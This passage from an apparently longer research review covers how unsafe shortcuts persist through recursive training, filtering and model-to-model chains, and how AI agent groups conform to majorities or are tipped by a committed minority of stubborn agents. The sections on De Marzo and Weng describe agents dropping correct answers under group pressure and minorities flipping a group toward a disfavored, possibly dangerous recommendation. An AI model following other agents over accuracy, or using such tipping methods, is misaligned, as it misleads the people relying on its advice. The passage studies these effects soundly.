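| Fresh human share of each pool | Shortcut in the pool | Shortcut in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
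| 50% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| All | 10% | 6.0% |

Even a small share of human data keeps the shortcut from disappearing. Developers add this data to preserve rare knowledge and uncommon ways of writing, but it also brings back rare harms unless they select it carefully.

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that catastrophic collapse is often an artefact of experiments that replace all the data, and that the more realistic danger is a model that handles common patterns well but loses the variety of human life. Such a model could look safe on average while failing people in unusual circumstances.

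Counting rare cases can also hide a loss of typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained image generators on small pools of real and generated pictures of clothing, in which bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original level. The researchers had added random noise to some of the generated pictures, which led the classifier to label other items as bags and blurred the pictures that did show bags. A count of reckless answers could likewise stay steady while the kind of recklessness changed.

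Filtering, a common remedy, can speed up the loss. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations that can't share their data and therefore judge synthetic examples against an incomplete local collection. They proved that this selection removes rare cases missing from the local collection and speeds up collapse. If a company kept only answers that resembled its records of new houses, it would discard both careful and reckless advice about old houses.

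### Passing a text from model to model

Models can also influence one another without any training, when one model's reply becomes part of the next model's prompt. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of this kind with six models. The first copy of a model received a human-written text, and each later copy received the previous copy's version. The instructions were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They started from 20 texts and ran each chain for 50 steps.

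A classifier scored each version for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero with every model and instruction. The researchers measured how strongly texts were pulled toward a fixed level by fitting a line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score. The closer the slope is to zero, the less the starting text matters and the stronger the pull. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length, and looser instructions strengthened the pull. Results were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts.

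This is a narrow kind of dilution, because a courteous recommendation to leave the power on would score close to zero from the start. Perez and colleagues cite earlier chain experiments in which models, like people, favored gender stereotypes and information about threats. A text's wording may therefore become more polite while its content becomes more harmful as it passes along a chain.

Toxicity after one step did not reliably predict toxicity later in the chain. When the models wrote new texts inspired by an earlier one, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only the first versions would have chosen the more toxic model for a long chain.

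Networks of models behave somewhat differently from chains. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary simulations in which ten copies of a model exchanged stories for ten rounds. The stories generally grew more alike, and did so fastest when every copy could read every other copy's story. But they did not grow more alike when the researchers told the models to make their stories as different as possible.

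### Groups that settle on what their members disfavor

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly models follow a majority. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, from political questions to cats versus dogs. In each simulation, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two positions. The software repeatedly picked one copy, showed it the other copies' positions, and asked it to choose one to support. The copies had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

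Let m be the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first position closely followed the formula

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly agents follow the group, and the *individual bias*, h, measures how far they lean toward one position. A group can remain stuck on the position its members disfavor if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

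√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Suppose agents lean toward the breaker method with h = 0.1 and β = 2. In an evenly split group, an agent would choose the breaker method 60 percent of the time. The limit on h is 0.27, so the group can get stuck. If more than about 60 percent of agents support the shortcut at first, support tends to rise to about 97 percent. If fewer do, nearly all agents end up supporting the breaker method. The group therefore dilutes a shortcut that starts at 10 percent and amplifies one that starts at 70 percent.

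With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the pairs met the condition for getting stuck, compared with about 60 percent with a small Gemini model and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. But when 90 percent of agents supported biological sex classification at the start, virtually every group settled on that. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy.

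"Misaligned" in this study means contrary to the model's own tendency, not necessarily harmful. The agents also had to answer without explaining their reasoning, so they had little basis for resisting the group. The study shows that conformity can override a preference, but not how often it would override a firm refusal to do something dangerous.

### How a committed minority can win

A minority that never changes its mind can push a group past its tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 "stubborn" agents to a group of 50, all supporting the position the group disfavored on the gender question. The group switched to that position and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents caused only a temporary change.

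According to their equations, about 14 stubborn agents in the light-switch example would be enough to convert a group of 50 that almost unanimously supported the breaker method. The 14 would make up 22 percent of the enlarged group, and after they left, support for the shortcut would be about 97 percent. In some of the cases that De Marzo and colleagues studied, fewer than 10 percent were enough.

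The minority can also seem larger than it is. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few that post constantly could have the effect of many. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had already found that a committed minority could overturn a convention that agents had established through local interactions.

Conformity usually makes rare behavior rarer, but in these results it helps rare behavior spread, because stubborn agents never change their position and each agent they persuade makes the next easier to persuade.

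### Do larger models conform more?

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested conformity in 11 models using 3,299 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Each model answered the questions alone, then again after six other agents had answered. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five model families abandoned an average of 23.5 percent of the answers they had gotten right alone. If the six had been right in earlier rounds, the average rose to 31.3 percent.

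Larger models were generally more independent. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 gave up 95.3 percent of its correct answers when faced with a wrong majority, compared with 28.9 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version. De Marzo and colleagues report the opposite, that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. The findings may differ because of the tasks. A stronger model can often work out the answer to a reasoning question for itself, but it can't check its choice that way when asked to pick a side.

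Conformity within a conversation should be easier to undo than a change from training. The agents' parameters stay the same, so a developer can restore each agent's original behavior by starting a new conversation without the earlier opinions. Retraining changes the parameters themselves, so the new behavior can appear in any conversation.

Developers would lose this advantage if they trained a new model on records of such conversations. In the light-switch example, the original agents lean toward the breaker method, but after 14 stubborn agents have joined and left, 97 percent of the group recommends the shortcut. A model that faithfully imitated the group's later answers would recommend the shortcut 97 percent of the time, even in a new conversation with no one else present.
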